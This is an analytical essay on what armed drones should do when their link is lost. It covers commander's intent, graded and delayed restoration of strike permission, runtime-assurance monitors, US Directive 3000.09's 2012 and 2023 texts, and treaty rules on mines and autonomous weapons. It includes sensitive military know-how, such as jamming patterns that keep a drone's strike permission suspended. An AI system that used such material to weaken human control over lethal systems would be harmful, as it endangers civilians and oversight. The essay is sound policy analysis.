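Armies write a short statement, called the commander's intent, that lists the key tasks and gives the purpose officers should follow when they lose contact. In *Commander's Intent for Machines*, a 2025 article for the Modern War Institute, US Army officer Matthew Corbett proposed loading a version of this statement into drones.

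His example is a unit searching for important enemy weapons with small drones. Jamming cuts the drones off soon after launch, and they switch to their preloaded tasks. Each one flies to the search areas in order and compares what its camera sees with a ranked list of targets. If satellite navigation is down too, it works out its position from motion sensors and a map it builds as it flies. When it finds a target on the list, it estimates the target's coordinates. It then flies back to where it lost the link, and on towards its operator, until it can report.

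In this example, the drone doesn't attack, so people still decide whether to fire, but its report arrives late. A drone that finds a truck 15 kilometres inside the jammed area and flies back at 60 km/h delivers its report 15 minutes later. If such trucks move on at random, after 30 minutes on average, there is only a 61% chance that the truck is still there. The artillery officer also relies on the drone's software to have recognised the truck correctly, so the drone should bring back a picture as well as a grid reference. Corbett accepts that relaying coordinates would probably lead to a lethal strike by somebody else.

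Corbett's proposal covers less than its name implies. He concentrates on the key tasks rather than the purpose behind them, because the tasks are the easiest part to turn into instructions for a machine. His drones hold a well-chosen task list, but if the enemy weapons have all moved to an area that isn't on it, the drones will search the empty areas and come home. This limit is probably a strength in a weapon, because people can check a task list before launch much more easily than they can check how software will interpret a purpose.

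Corbett wrote that the necessary technologies existed but that no single military drone combined them. For example, software could already extract tasks from written orders, but researchers had done little work on military orders.

### Removing one permission at a time

A written order can also change what the drone may do as conditions get worse, as in Burak Oktenli's scheme, where a weapon loses only the permissions whose evidence has failed. To apply it, engineers would list the evidence that each action requires. The list could include the health of the sensors, the identity of the target, the age of the data and the distance to protected sites. For the crossroads drone, the result might be:

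| Situation | Navigate | Watch and track | Strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link, position and camera all working | Yes | Yes | When the operator orders it |
| Link lost, order still valid | Yes | Yes | The marked vehicle only |
| Link lost, order expired | Yes | Yes | No |
| Link lost, smoke over the target | Yes | Only to find the vehicle again | No |
| Link lost, satellite position unreliable | By camera and motion sensors | Yes | No |

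Lawyers and commanders could check a table like this before anyone used the weapon, but they would struggle to check the software that recognises vehicles, which may contain millions of numbers that nobody wrote by hand.

Something has to enforce the table even if that software goes wrong. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a method called runtime assurance, in which a separate program monitors the autonomous software and can steer the machine into a fail-safe condition. This program is deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produce the same response, so engineers can test it more thoroughly than the autonomous software. The guidebook calls it a significant challenge to define the boundary of safe behaviour and check it in real time.

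*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise uses conventional software for recovery actions. It grades them by severity:

1. correct the course
2. carry on with reduced speed or capability
3. stop temporarily in a safe state that the machine can leave again
4. abort, by going back to the start or entering a safe state that it can't leave.

A ground robot can use all four. A fixed-wing drone can't stop, so its nearest equivalent to a temporary halt is to circle.

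Hardware can enforce the limit more firmly. *Toward Intelligent Autonomous Agents for Cyber Defense* (Kott, Thomas and colleagues, 2018) reported on a NATO workshop that discussed keeping lethal equipment physically separate from the learning software, so that even a rogue program couldn't reach it. People or simpler software would control the lethal part. On a one-way drone, the recognition software could steer while a separate circuit controlled the fuze. If the order had expired, the drone could still fly and watch, but its warhead wouldn't explode if it dived at a bus by mistake. The impact could still kill someone, but far fewer people than an explosion would.

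### Getting permission back

Contact often returns, and the software must then determine whether the drone may strike again. Oktenli argues in an article for the Modern War Institute that a drone should lose permissions immediately and regain them slowly. If software restores permissions as quickly as it removes them, the drone regains full permission as soon as one reading improves, even if the improvement lasts only a moment.

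Engineers have long dealt with a similar problem in thermostats. If the heating came on just below 20 degrees and went off just above it, it would keep switching on and off. A thermostat might instead turn the heating on at 19 degrees and off at 21, and leave it as it is in between. This gap is called hysteresis. A drone could use one by suspending strikes when it receives fewer than 70% of heartbeats and allowing them again only when it receives more than 90%. It could also require the higher rate to last for a set time first.

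The timeline below compares two rules for a drone that has an order to strike but may do so only while it has contact. Both rules suspend permission to strike after 5 seconds without contact. Instant restoration returns permission with the first message, while delayed restoration requires 30 seconds of steady contact and a new confirmation from the operator.

| Time | Link | Instant restoration | Delayed restoration |
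|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Drops | May strike | May strike |
| 5 s | Timeout | Suspended | Suspended |
| 20 s | Returns | May strike | Suspended, count starts |
| 28 s | Drops | May strike | Suspended |
| 33 s | Timeout | Suspended | Suspended, count cancelled |
| 40 s | Returns | May strike | Suspended, count restarts |
| 46 s | Drops | May strike | Suspended |
| 51 s | Timeout | Suspended | Suspended, count cancelled |
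| 60 s | Returns and holds | May strike | Suspended, count restarts |
| 90 s | Steady for 30 s | May strike | Suspended, drone asks the operator |
| 95 s | Operator confirms | May strike | May strike |

With instant restoration, permission to strike changes six times in a minute. Twice after the first outage, the drone is still allowed to strike for five seconds after the link has gone again, from 28 to 33 seconds and from 46 to 51. That is long enough for a Hornet to finish its dive. With delayed restoration, permission changes only twice.

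A system that is stable in every mode can become unstable if it switches modes too fast. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026), a paper on autonomous software, draws on a 1999 result by the control theorists Hespanha and Morse that, under certain conditions, such a system stays stable if it spends long enough in each mode on average. Similarly, a drone that turned towards its target whenever permission returned, and away whenever it lapsed, could run out of fuel before it attacked or got home.

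An opponent can exploit instant restoration by choosing when to stop jamming. The drone might regain permission just as a bus pulls up, before the operator has time to look. Delayed restoration prevents this, but makes it easier for the opponent to stop the drone from attacking at all. In the example, the opponent can keep permission suspended by repeatedly jamming for 6 seconds and pausing for 29, because contact never lasts 30 seconds. The jammer is on only 17% of the time, whereas with instant restoration it would have to block every message.

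Oktenli's proposal would also accept new input from the operator as grounds for restoring permission. If the operator could already see the crossroads through a second drone, one authenticated confirmation could restore permission within a second, without the 30-second wait. He doesn't set a single waiting time, because a system defending a base against a mass attack needs to recover faster than a loitering weapon near civilians.

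He would also tie each restored permission to the evidence that justified it. If the drone regained permission to strike while tracking one vehicle, it would lose that permission when the software switched to another vehicle, or when the position estimate or recognition software changed before the strike. This works when the software detects the change. If the tracker drifted from an armoured vehicle to a pile of debris without registering a new target, the drone would keep its permission to strike.

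Recovery after an accident takes longer. *ARC-2* (2026), a proposal for governing AI systems in general, would restore a suspended system in steps. People would first confirm each consequential action before the system carries it out, then supervise a trial period, and then audit what went wrong. A system whose authority had been revoked entirely would also need new certification. Nobody could complete these steps during a flight, but an army could apply them to a whole drone model after a wrong strike. *ARC-2* argues that if suspension is permanent, operators will try to avoid detection instead of fixing the fault. Similarly, drone crews may switch off a cautious default if it keeps ruining their missions, and some civilian autopilots allow this.

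### Standards and test rules

The most relevant engineering standard is 7009-2024, on the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems, published in July 2024 by IEEE (2024), a professional association for engineers. It sets out methods and tools for developing and using fail-safe mechanisms. According to StandICT.eu's *Standard for Fail-Safe Design of Autonomous and Semi-Autonomous Systems*, these include procedures for measuring and certifying how well a system fails safely, on a scale from weak to strong, though IEEE's own abstract doesn't mention the scale. Somebody has to choose a drone's safe state before anyone can test how reliably the drone reaches it.

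In November 2024, IEEE authorised a follow-on project, P7009.1, on how to intervene when an autonomous system behaves abnormally. In June 2026, *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* still listed it as forthcoming.

The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational and live-fire tests of autonomous systems and systems that use AI. Testers must combine live trials with simulation to explore failures and degraded states safely, and must evaluate whether users can predict what a system will do when it leaves its expected operating conditions. They must also support ways to disengage a fielded system or return it to a safer mode if it performs badly. The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until test methods for them mature.

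None of these procedures is specific to a lost link. Oktenli complains that the Department of Defense requires most of the necessary elements but has no standard measure of how a weapon's permissions change over time. He wants testers to jam and deceive the weapon while plotting what it is allowed to do at each moment. The plot would show whether permission lapsed when it should have, and whether short bursts of interference could restore it too early.

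The 2025 guidebook leaves out automatic systems without complex rules. It may therefore not cover a plain return-to-base plan on a remotely piloted drone, although plans like that went wrong in several of the crashes described earlier. The guidebook does note that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often incomplete, inconsistent or impossible to test. For example, "The drone shall respond safely to a loss of communications" is too vague to test, whereas testers could check a rule that the drone suspends strikes within 5 seconds of the last valid message.

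Very little evidence compares one default with another. The closest public work is a simulation in Oktenli's self-published *Authority-Governed UAV Autonomy for Contested Environments* (2026). Its drone has four levels of authority, and the software moves between them according to its estimate of how reliable the sensors are. Oktenli ran the simulation 250 times in a web browser across five scenarios, including radio loss, false satellite positions and several failures at once. The software detected a collapse in estimated reliability in under 200 milliseconds and changed the drone's authority in about 150.

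Those times come from a simulated clock, so they may not hold on real hardware. But a timeout lasts seconds anyway, so speed matters less than whether graded authority leads to fewer wrong strikes or more successful ones. His summary can't show this because it includes no comparison with a drone that carried on or flew home.

Researchers already have tools for a better test. Devitt describes an add-on for a military simulation framework that lets analysts corrupt sensor readings, delay messages and drop packets. Researchers could use it to simulate the same missions, with the same outages, under four defaults: abort, continue, continue until expiry, and graded permissions. They could then count correct strikes, wrong strikes and lost drones under each default. The results would still depend on how often the simulated targets moved and civilians appeared, so researchers would first need to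 collect those rates from real operations.

### Situations nobody wrote down

Every scheme in this section depends on people predicting what the drone will meet. Devitt cites the Prussian field marshal Moltke, the source of the saying that no plan survives first contact with the enemy. Devitt also cites the battle of Goose Green in the 1982 Falklands War, where a detailed, phased plan nearly led British forces to disaster. The soldiers there could abandon the plan, but a drone with a written order can choose only among the responses that somebody gave it.

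Writing more rules is of limited help because no team can consider every combination of conditions. Twenty yes-or-no conditions, such as whether it is dark or whether the vehicle is moving, produce more than a million combinations. The order therefore needs a general rule for anything it doesn't cover, and the safest is usually to stop and carry out the final action.

That rule works only if the drone can detect that it is somewhere unfamiliar. Devitt compares this with the relevance problem in cognitive science, the difficulty of knowing which of countless facts matter in a given situation. In her example, a sensor identifies an enemy truck with 95% confidence, but the objects are cardboard cut-outs of wheels. The software detects nothing unusual, so it never applies the general rule.

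Broad abort conditions cover some cases that nobody foresaw. If a drone must abort its attack whenever it detects a person within 50 metres of the target, its designers don't have to predict whether that person will be a medic, a child or a soldier surrendering. The drone will also abort many attacks that would have been lawful, and an opponent could protect a truck by placing mannequins beside it that the drone mistakes for people.

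A directive can leave out something the machine should do. Devitt asks whether an uncrewed vessel on a secret mission should help a stranded boat carrying Australian citizens, even though helping would reveal its position. If the directive doesn't mention rescue, the vessel will sail past, whereas an officer in contact could change its orders in a minute.

Reusing old directives adds another risk. Devitt expects armed forces to build a library of them, so that only the first for each weapon takes a lot of work. But the library would also make it easy to send out a drone with rules written for a different place.

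## What US policy requires of weapons that lose contact

From November 2012 to January 2023, the US Department of Defense had a rule specifically for weapons that lose contact. It was in the first version of Directive 3000.09, the department's main policy on autonomy in weapons, and applied to semi-autonomous weapons on board unmanned platforms or integrated with them. Designers had to make sure that "in the event of degraded or lost communications" such a weapon would not select and engage targets or target groups "that have not been previously selected by an authorized human operator".

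### What the 2012 clause allowed

Under this clause, the drone sent to the crossroads could finish its attack because the operator had already selected the vehicle. The drone could strike the vehicle where it stood or follow it down the road. If the vehicle had gone, the drone could not attack another of the same type, even one that the operator would certainly have chosen. The clause also ruled out a drone that waits for its operator to choose a target while it has contact but attacks the best match once contact ends.

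The clause limited which targets a weapon could attack after losing contact, but it did not set a default behavior. A weapon could return, circle, land or complete its attack and still comply. The clause also did not limit how long before the attack the operator could choose the target. An order to hit a parked truck two hours' flight away would have met the requirement as fully as an order given four seconds before impact.

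The word "degraded" extended the rule to partial failures, such as a link that still carries video but no commands. The directive gave no threshold, so it is unclear whether the rule would have covered a drone that received 70% of its heartbeat signals.

The directive did not cover several kinds of weapon, including mines and munitions that an operator guides by hand, for which the Department gave laser- and wire-guided munitions as examples. An FPV drone that a pilot steers all the way to impact could arguably count as hand-guided too. If so, adding target lock would bring it under the policy.

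The clause was also not an absolute ban, because it only helped define which weapons could go through the ordinary approval process. Other weapons needed approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding, so those officials could have approved a weapon that chose its own targets after losing contact. In 2021, the news outlet Breaking Defense reported that official policy required a human in decisions to use lethal force against people. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* corrected this, noting that the directive does not require a "human in the loop".

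### How the clause disappeared

In 2017, the US Department of Defense updated some titles and references in the directive but did not change the clause. It replaced the whole directive on 25 January 2023. The new version, *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), has no equivalent clause in its sections on policy, responsibilities, testing, senior review or the new working group. Its glossary mentions communications only in the definition of failure, which lists communications degradation and jamming among the possible causes.

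The official announcement did not explain why the department deleted the lost-communications clause. In *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, Garamone (2023) attributed the revision to changes in technology, the department's structure and the security environment, and wrote that the core of the directive was unchanged. Five days later, an unnamed official explained several other wording changes to civil society groups. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), the official said the department had removed a phrase about losing control of a weapon to unauthorised parties partly because people kept asking how "control" differed from "judgment". Human Rights Watch recorded no reason for deleting the lost-communications clause.

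Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted the 2012 directive, commented on the most significant changes paragraph by paragraph in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), but he did not mention this one either.

The drafters most likely thought the clause was redundant. Under the 2023 text, a semi-autonomous weapon is exempt from senior review only if it has no mode in which its makers intend it to work as an autonomous weapon. A drone that starts choosing its own targets when the link drops has such a mode, so it would generally need approval from three senior officials, as it would have under the 2012 text.

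If so, the deletion changed little for weapons designed to choose new targets, but it matters more for weapons that do so by mistake. The 2012 clause required weapons to be designed not to select new targets without contact, whereas the 2023 exemption depends on what the designers intended. Suppose a drone loses its link and its tracking software jumps to a different vehicle. The drone still qualifies for the exemption because nobody intended it to have an autonomous mode.

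A general duty to minimise failures covers that fault, but the department weakened it. In 2012, the directive required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons were robust enough, while the 2023 version requires them to provide "sufficient confidence", which Scharre calls a softer requirement. The deletion also leaves the directive with no instruction for programme managers to decide what a weapon does when it loses contact.

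### Attacks that run past their limits

Both versions have another rule that can apply after a lost link. Under the 2012 text, a weapon that could not complete an attack in the time its commander and operator intended had to end the attack or "seek" more operator input before continuing. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) interpreted this as extending human judgement beyond the design stage.

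The 2023 text adds limits on geographic area and other conditions. Scharre concludes that the department can no longer field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. The new text also replaces "seek" with "obtain", a change that may be only stylistic but matters when no operator can answer. A drone can seek input by sending a request over a jammed channel, and the 2012 text left it unclear whether the drone could then continue the attack. Obtaining input requires a reply, so under the 2023 text, a drone must end an attack that has passed its limits if it can't reach an operator.

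Losing contact alone does not trigger this rule. Suppose a commander allows an attack within 2 kilometres of the crossroads and within 30 minutes of launch. The drone loses its link at minute 12 and would arrive at minute 25, so it can strike. If a headwind delays its arrival until minute 33, it has to break off unless it receives input from the operator. If the commander had allowed three hours, the drone could still strike despite the delay.

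The time limit therefore works like an expiry time, but the commander chooses its length, and the directive does not require that choice to reflect how long the order is likely to stay valid. A three-hour limit on an attack against a parked truck would be within the commander's intentions but almost useless as a safeguard.

The directive also does not define what ending an attack involves, which matters most for a one-way drone that cannot fly home. A drone with fuel to spare could circle until contact returns, since it needs the operator's input only before it continues the attack.

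| What the weapon does without contact | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Flies home, circles or lands | Allowed | Allowed |
| Strikes the marked vehicle within the commander's limits | Allowed | Allowed |
| Strikes the marked vehicle after the time limit | Only after seeking operator input | Only after obtaining operator input |
| Strikes one truck in a convoy that the operator selected | Allowed | Allowed |
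| Finds a new vehicle of the same type and strikes it | Only with senior approval | Only with senior approval |

### A target group chosen in advance

An operator can select a group instead of a single target, and the weapon may then attack members of that group after losing contact. The 2012 directive did not define "specific target group", and Scharre writes that the term caused considerable confusion. Someone could have argued that all the enemy tanks in a valley were one group. Under that reading, the lost-communications clause would not have prevented a drone that had lost contact from searching the valley and attacking any tank it found.

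The 2023 glossary added the definition that excludes a model of tank. Scharre considers this the most significant clarification in the directive. The definition narrows what a semi-autonomous weapon may attack after losing contact, so the 2023 text is stricter than the 2012 text on this point, despite the missing clause.

However, a group of targets can change after the operator selects it. Suppose an operator selects a convoy of eight trucks and then loses contact with the drone. By the time the drone arrives, the convoy has stopped at a fuel station beside four civilian trucks. If the software cannot tell the trucks apart and picks one at random, the drone has a one in three chance of hitting a civilian truck. Hitting one would be an unintended engagement under the directive, because the operator never selected those four. But the drone would still count as semi-autonomous, even if its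 software tracked the convoy badly.

Missiles that lock on to a target after launch raise a similar problem. The Department of Defense counts them as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets will be in the seeker's view when it switches on. This rule is reasonable for a short flight. A vehicle that drives off at 30 km/h just after launch could be anywhere within 500 metres a minute later, an area of about 0.8 square kilometres. After half an hour, it could be anywhere within 15 kilometres, an area of about 700 square kilometres.

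The definition sets no minimum probability. A crew could choose the time and place as carefully as possible, lose contact for half an hour and still have little idea which vehicles the seeker would find. Read literally, the definition would make the weapon semi-autonomous, although in practice its software would be choosing the target.

### Weapons with two modes

Many weapons can work with or without an operator's approval for each target. Scharre cites the Patriot missile system and Aegis, a combat system on US Navy ships. He writes that the 2023 text makes clear that a weapon with an autonomous mode needs review. Some defensive systems are exempt.

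In a drone, the second mode may be a few lines of code that run only when the link is lost. Even if the drone requests approval on every flight for a year before that code runs, it still needs review, because the requirement depends on whether the mode exists, not how often crews use it.

A mode that the manufacturer installed but locked is harder to classify. The policy section exempts only weapons "without any modes of operation" intended to be autonomous, which suggests that a locked mode should count. But the test in the directive's flow chart is whether the weapon is "only intended to be used" as a semi-autonomous one, and a programme office could answer yes if it planned to keep the mode locked. If a commander's forces later unlocked the mode, they would need specific approval before using it, unless an exemption applied.

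Changing the default on a weapon already in service can also require new tests. The directive uses the term "state transition matrix" for a table of how a system can move from one operating state to another. A drone's lost-link default is one entry in that table, so an update that changes it from "return home" to "search for targets" may require a complete new round of operational tests.

A weapon that has passed senior review needs another review if the countermeasures it is expected to face change substantially. For example, officials might approve a weapon assuming its link would drop for a few seconds at a time. If the enemy starts jamming the link for hours, that approval may no longer be enough. The directive does not say how large a change has to be, so whether a new review happens depends largely on whether someone in the programme reports the change.

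### Supervised weapons without a supervisor

Some defensive weapons choose their own targets while an operator watches and can stop them. They need no senior review if they defend bases, ships or vehicles against objects such as missiles and drones. The 2012 version of the policy required the weapon to be at the site it protected, where people could switch it off by hand. Scharre points out that the 2023 version removes this requirement. Without senior review, a networked gun can now defend a base from some distance away, or a gun can defend an uncrewed ship.

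If the network fails, the operators can neither see what the gun is shooting at nor stop it. The 2012 lost-communications clause would not have helped, because it covered only semi-autonomous weapons. Two glossary entries provide the best argument for a safeguard. Under one, a supervised weapon must be designed so that operators can end its attacks before unacceptable damage occurs, even if the weapon fails. The other lists communications degradation as a cause of failure. Together, they suggest that designers should plan for a broken link, for example by making the gun stop firing after a set time without contact.

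The directive does not spell this out, and stopping the gun is risky because an opponent could jam the network just before a missile attack and leave the base undefended. A gun on an isolated stretch of coast might reasonably keep firing at incoming missiles for some minutes after losing contact, while one near an airport should probably stop at once.

### Waivers and the public record

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Scharre calls this an escape clause. In 2012, the three reviewing officials had to request a waiver together, but since 2023 any one of them has been able to request one. An official might do so during a war if heavy jamming created a need for drones that find their own targets.

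Outsiders know very little about how the department applies these rules. According to Human Rights Watch, a spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through senior review. When asked again in January 2023, an official declined to discuss individual weapons. The 2019 statement could mean that nobody had proposed a weapon that needed review, or that programme offices had classified their weapons to avoid one. The directive applies only to the Department of Defense, not to the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

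### The revision ordered in 2026

In early June 2026, a presidential memorandum on national security gave the Pentagon 90 days, until around the beginning of September, to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*, a Spanish-language version of a Bloomberg report. The Washington Post reported that no new version had appeared by the end of September, according to a Russian-language summary in RTVI's *«Смерть от тысячи порезов»*. Unless the Pentagon has replaced it since, the 2023 policy still applies, and nothing public indicates what a new one would require when a weapon loses contact.

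Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argued for updating the existing definitions. A few sentences in such an update could restore the 2012 clause on lost contact, extend it to supervised weapons, and require commanders to set a time limit based on how quickly the target or its surroundings are likely to change. Congress may also add its own rules. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported a first step in July, although a panel's approval does not by itself make the rules law.

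The Pentagon's targeting doctrine may be moving in a different direction. In April 2026, the Pentagon approved a revised version of the doctrine but did not publish it. Bloomberg saw the document, and NDTV carried its report under the title *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. In a chapter on the future, the Pentagon envisages a shift from systems in which a human initiates actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring".

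Losing contact affects these two arrangements very differently. If a person has to start every attack, no new attacks begin while contact is lost, much as US bombers turned back unless they received a go order. If a person only monitors, attacks can continue after the only person who could stop them has lost the ability to do so. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions, and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The official was describing current practice, so the statement can be true even if the doctrine is an accurate guide to future practice.

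Even when a rule is clear, someone has to check whether weapons comply with it after they enter service. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, surveyed officials from 10 of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. Officials from three of the 10 did not know whether their projects would be continuously monitored after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small and includes tools that are not weapons, and some projects were at an early stage. But without monitoring, the Pentagon could easily miss a lost-link default that worked in tests but started failing when an opponent changed its jamming.

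The 2023 directive leaves weapon design mainly to the individual armed services, but a planned new command could also affect who chooses these defaults. On 30 September 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command with "service-like authorities", according to MeriTalk's *Hegseth Unveils Plans for Autonomous Warfare Command*. The command could set common lost-link rules, so that a drone from one service behaves as troops from another expect. However, the plan puts more emphasis on speed, with engineers and operators changing designs together as they learn. Frequent updates would give crews better defaults sooner, but each could also change a default without enough testing.

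The command is due to be established about a year after the announcement. Vincent (2026) reported in December, in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, that the project's leaders had set the first deadlines for preparing the command.

### British policy

The British defence ministry's 2022 policy on military AI requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can provide this by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. Losing the link ends supervision, but the limits still apply, so a British drone could continue without contact and comply with the policy, provided the limits were tight enough for the situation. Compliance would then depend on decisions made before launch, much as it does under the US rule on time and area.

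British and US definitions have differed more sharply. British doctrine published in 2017 reserved "autonomous" for systems that can understand higher-level intent, which is close to understanding a commander's reason for an order. A drone that loses contact and searches a road for any truck of a given type would probably not have qualified, although it is clearly autonomous under Directive 3000.09.

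## Treaty rules on weapons that nobody controls any longer

National policies such as Directive 3000.09 bind only the government that writes them. The oldest treaty rule on weapons out of control dates from 1907. During the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05, both navies laid contact mines, which explode when a ship touches them, and many drifted away. China's delegate told the Hague Peace Conference of 1907 that they had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians, many of them fishermen. The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII, and Article 1 forbids navies to use:

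- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless "one hour at most after the person who laid them ceases to control them"
- anchored contact mines that stay live after breaking loose from their moorings
- torpedoes that stay live after missing their target.

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 lets an unanchored contact mine stay live for up to one hour after the person who laid it loses control of it. This allowed a fleeing ship to drop mines in its pursuer's path. The treaty sets no fixed limit for an anchored mine that stays moored. Under Article 3, navies must do their utmost to make such mines harmless within a limited time and, once they stop watching them, warn shipping as soon as military needs allow.

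Navies followed these rules poorly. The two sides in the First World War laid more than 200,000 mines, and many that broke loose stayed live. Gaps in the convention made its rules easy to ignore. It applied only if every country in the war had joined, and Russia had not, so it formally bound nobody for most of the war. It required countries without suitable mines to convert their stocks "as soon as possible", but set no deadline. It also covers only contact mines, which excludes the magnetic mines that Germany began laying in 1939, because a ship can set those off without touching them.

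It is also hard to prove who broke the rules. In 2022, drifting mines turned up off Turkey and Romania, and in September one damaged a Romanian minesweeper. Russia said that storms had torn Ukrainian mines from their moorings, while Ukraine accused Russia of setting mines adrift. Even when investigators know which navy laid a live drifting mine, they may not know whether that navy left out the disarming device or the device failed after months in salt water.

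### Land mines with timers

The rules for land mines set numerical limits on failure rates. They are in Amended Protocol II (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty with separate protocols for different kinds of weapon. The United States, Russia, China and Ukraine have joined the protocol.

The technical annex to Amended Protocol II of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons sets two limits for anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft. No more than 10% of activated mines may fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup that deactivates it, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. Of 10,000 activated mines, up to 1,000 may therefore remain after 30 days, and up to ten may still work after 120 days. If 10% fail to destroy themselves and the backup fails independently, the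 backup's failure rate can be at most 1%.

The protocol defines self-deactivation as the irreversible exhaustion of an essential component, such as a battery. It is a good backup because a dead battery disables the mine even if everything else in it fails.

Hand-laid anti-personnel mines must meet the same limits unless they are in a marked and fenced area that soldiers monitor. Scattered anti-vehicle mines need a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism and a backup only "to the extent feasible", and the annex sets no maximum failure rate for them.

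| Weapon | What triggers the rule | What must happen | Time allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanchored contact mine | The person who laid it loses control | It becomes harmless | 1 hour |
| Anchored contact mine | It breaks loose | It becomes harmless | None |
| Torpedo | It misses | It becomes harmless | None |
| Scattered anti-personnel mine | Its placement | At least 90% destroy themselves | 30 days |
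| Scattered anti-personnel mine | Its placement | At least 99.9% stop working as mines | 120 days |

Both treaties allow a weapon to stay dangerous when nobody can recall it, but they limit how long for the weapons in the table. In Amended Protocol II, the time limit runs from placement because nobody controls a scattered mine after that. Mines don't need a timer if soldiers fence and watch the minefield. The designer therefore has to make the weapon become harmless on its own if people aren't going to end the danger themselves.

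Many governments thought even this was too weak. In 1997, a year after the protocol, they agreed on a separate treaty that bans all anti-personnel mines, including those with timers. The United States, Russia and China have not joined it.

### Whether the model fits a drone

Mines are a fairly close comparison to autonomous drones. In Arab News' *‘A moral red line’?*, Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde of the French Institute of International Relations calls an anti-personnel mine autonomous in the sense that it explodes when someone steps on it. Unlike a drone, though, a mine can't move toward its victims.

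In a current of 2 knots, a drifting mine moves about 3.7 kilometres in an hour, so it stays within an area of about 43 square kilometres. In the same time, a Hornet drone flying at 110 km/h could reach any point within about 38,000 square kilometres, slightly less than the area of Switzerland. A one-hour limit copied from the 1907 rule would allow the drone to carry its warhead anywhere in that area.

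One hour is also the wrong limit for most targets. If orders to attack a parked truck stay valid for 20 minutes on average, as in the earlier example, the limit would allow attacks when as few as 5% of those orders are still valid. It would also prevent a cruise missile from completing a four-hour flight to a bunker, because the missile would have to disarm itself with three hours to go, although its order would almost certainly still be valid.

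Negotiators could set different time limits for different targets, perhaps a few minutes for vehicles that resemble civilian ones and several hours for bunkers and warships. Armies would object more to the short limits. A drone that loses its link 40 kilometres from a truck needs another 22 minutes to reach it, so a 4.5-minute limit would stop the drone, while a one-hour limit would hardly affect it.

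The other two Hague rules fit drones better because they depend on events. A mine that breaks its mooring, and so leaves the place its crew chose, must become harmless. The equivalent event for a drone is crossing the edge of its permitted area. A torpedo that misses must also become harmless instead of running on until it hits another ship. A drone that cannot find its marked truck could follow the same rule, which would keep it from attacking another truck on the same road.

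Modern treaty law already makes self-destruction a condition for exempting some weapons that search for targets from a ban. The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) bans weapons that scatter small bombs, but exempts those with fewer than ten if each bomb weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation. Some artillery shells release submunitions that meet these conditions. They scan the ground for vehicles as they fall and destroy themselves if they find none. They search for well under a minute, whereas a loitering drone may search for hours.

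To make drones "harmless", a treaty would have to require them to take a final action as well as disarm, such as landing in a field chosen before launch, because they can't just sink or lie still as a disarmed mine can.

The failure rates could apply more directly. Ukraine used more than 10,000 Hornets in three months. If all of them had lost contact, a 10% failure rate would have left about 1,000 still operating past their limit, and a rate of one in 1,000 would have left about ten.

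Neither treaty defines loss of control precisely enough to cover a radio link that drops and returns every few seconds, and this gap would matter more for drones than it did for mines. If even a brief contact reset the time limit, a drone could keep operating for hours while its operator had no real chance to cancel the attack.

The second loophole is in Amended Protocol II, which lets an army stop fencing and watching a minefield if enemy action forces it to give up the area. That is reasonable for retreating soldiers, but a similar exception for drones would make the rule useless, because jamming is enemy action and one of the main reasons drones lose contact.

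### The text that the expert group agreed

Since 2024, governments that are party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) have worked on a text about autonomous weapons in a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE). The group adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, after 30 days of formal meetings over three years. The report sets out elements for a possible international instrument but is not binding.

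Paragraph 25 describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, "without intervention by a human being operating the system". According to an automatic transcript published by the United Nations, the group's chair said on the last day that this depends on what a system can do, not on its purpose or primary function. A drone that picks its own target only after losing contact would therefore come under paragraph 25 even if its link had never failed. A system with a locked autonomous mode probably would too. The US directive, by contrast, exempts weapons according to how their makers intend them to be used.

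The paragraph would not cover the drone sent to the crossroads, because it excludes systems whose users have themselves determined the specific target or group of targets. The chair gave a particular formation as an example of such a group, as distinct from a category of targets within which the system chooses. An attack on one marked vehicle would not be covered however long the drone flew without contact, although the ordinary law of war would still apply.

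Delegates had argued three days earlier about whether users should also have to determine when the attack happens. According to the transcript (United Nations, 2026), one draft would have excluded a system only if people had determined "the moment of engagement" as well as the target. The United Kingdom preferred to refer to the "circumstances" of engagement, and the United States to the timing of the attack.

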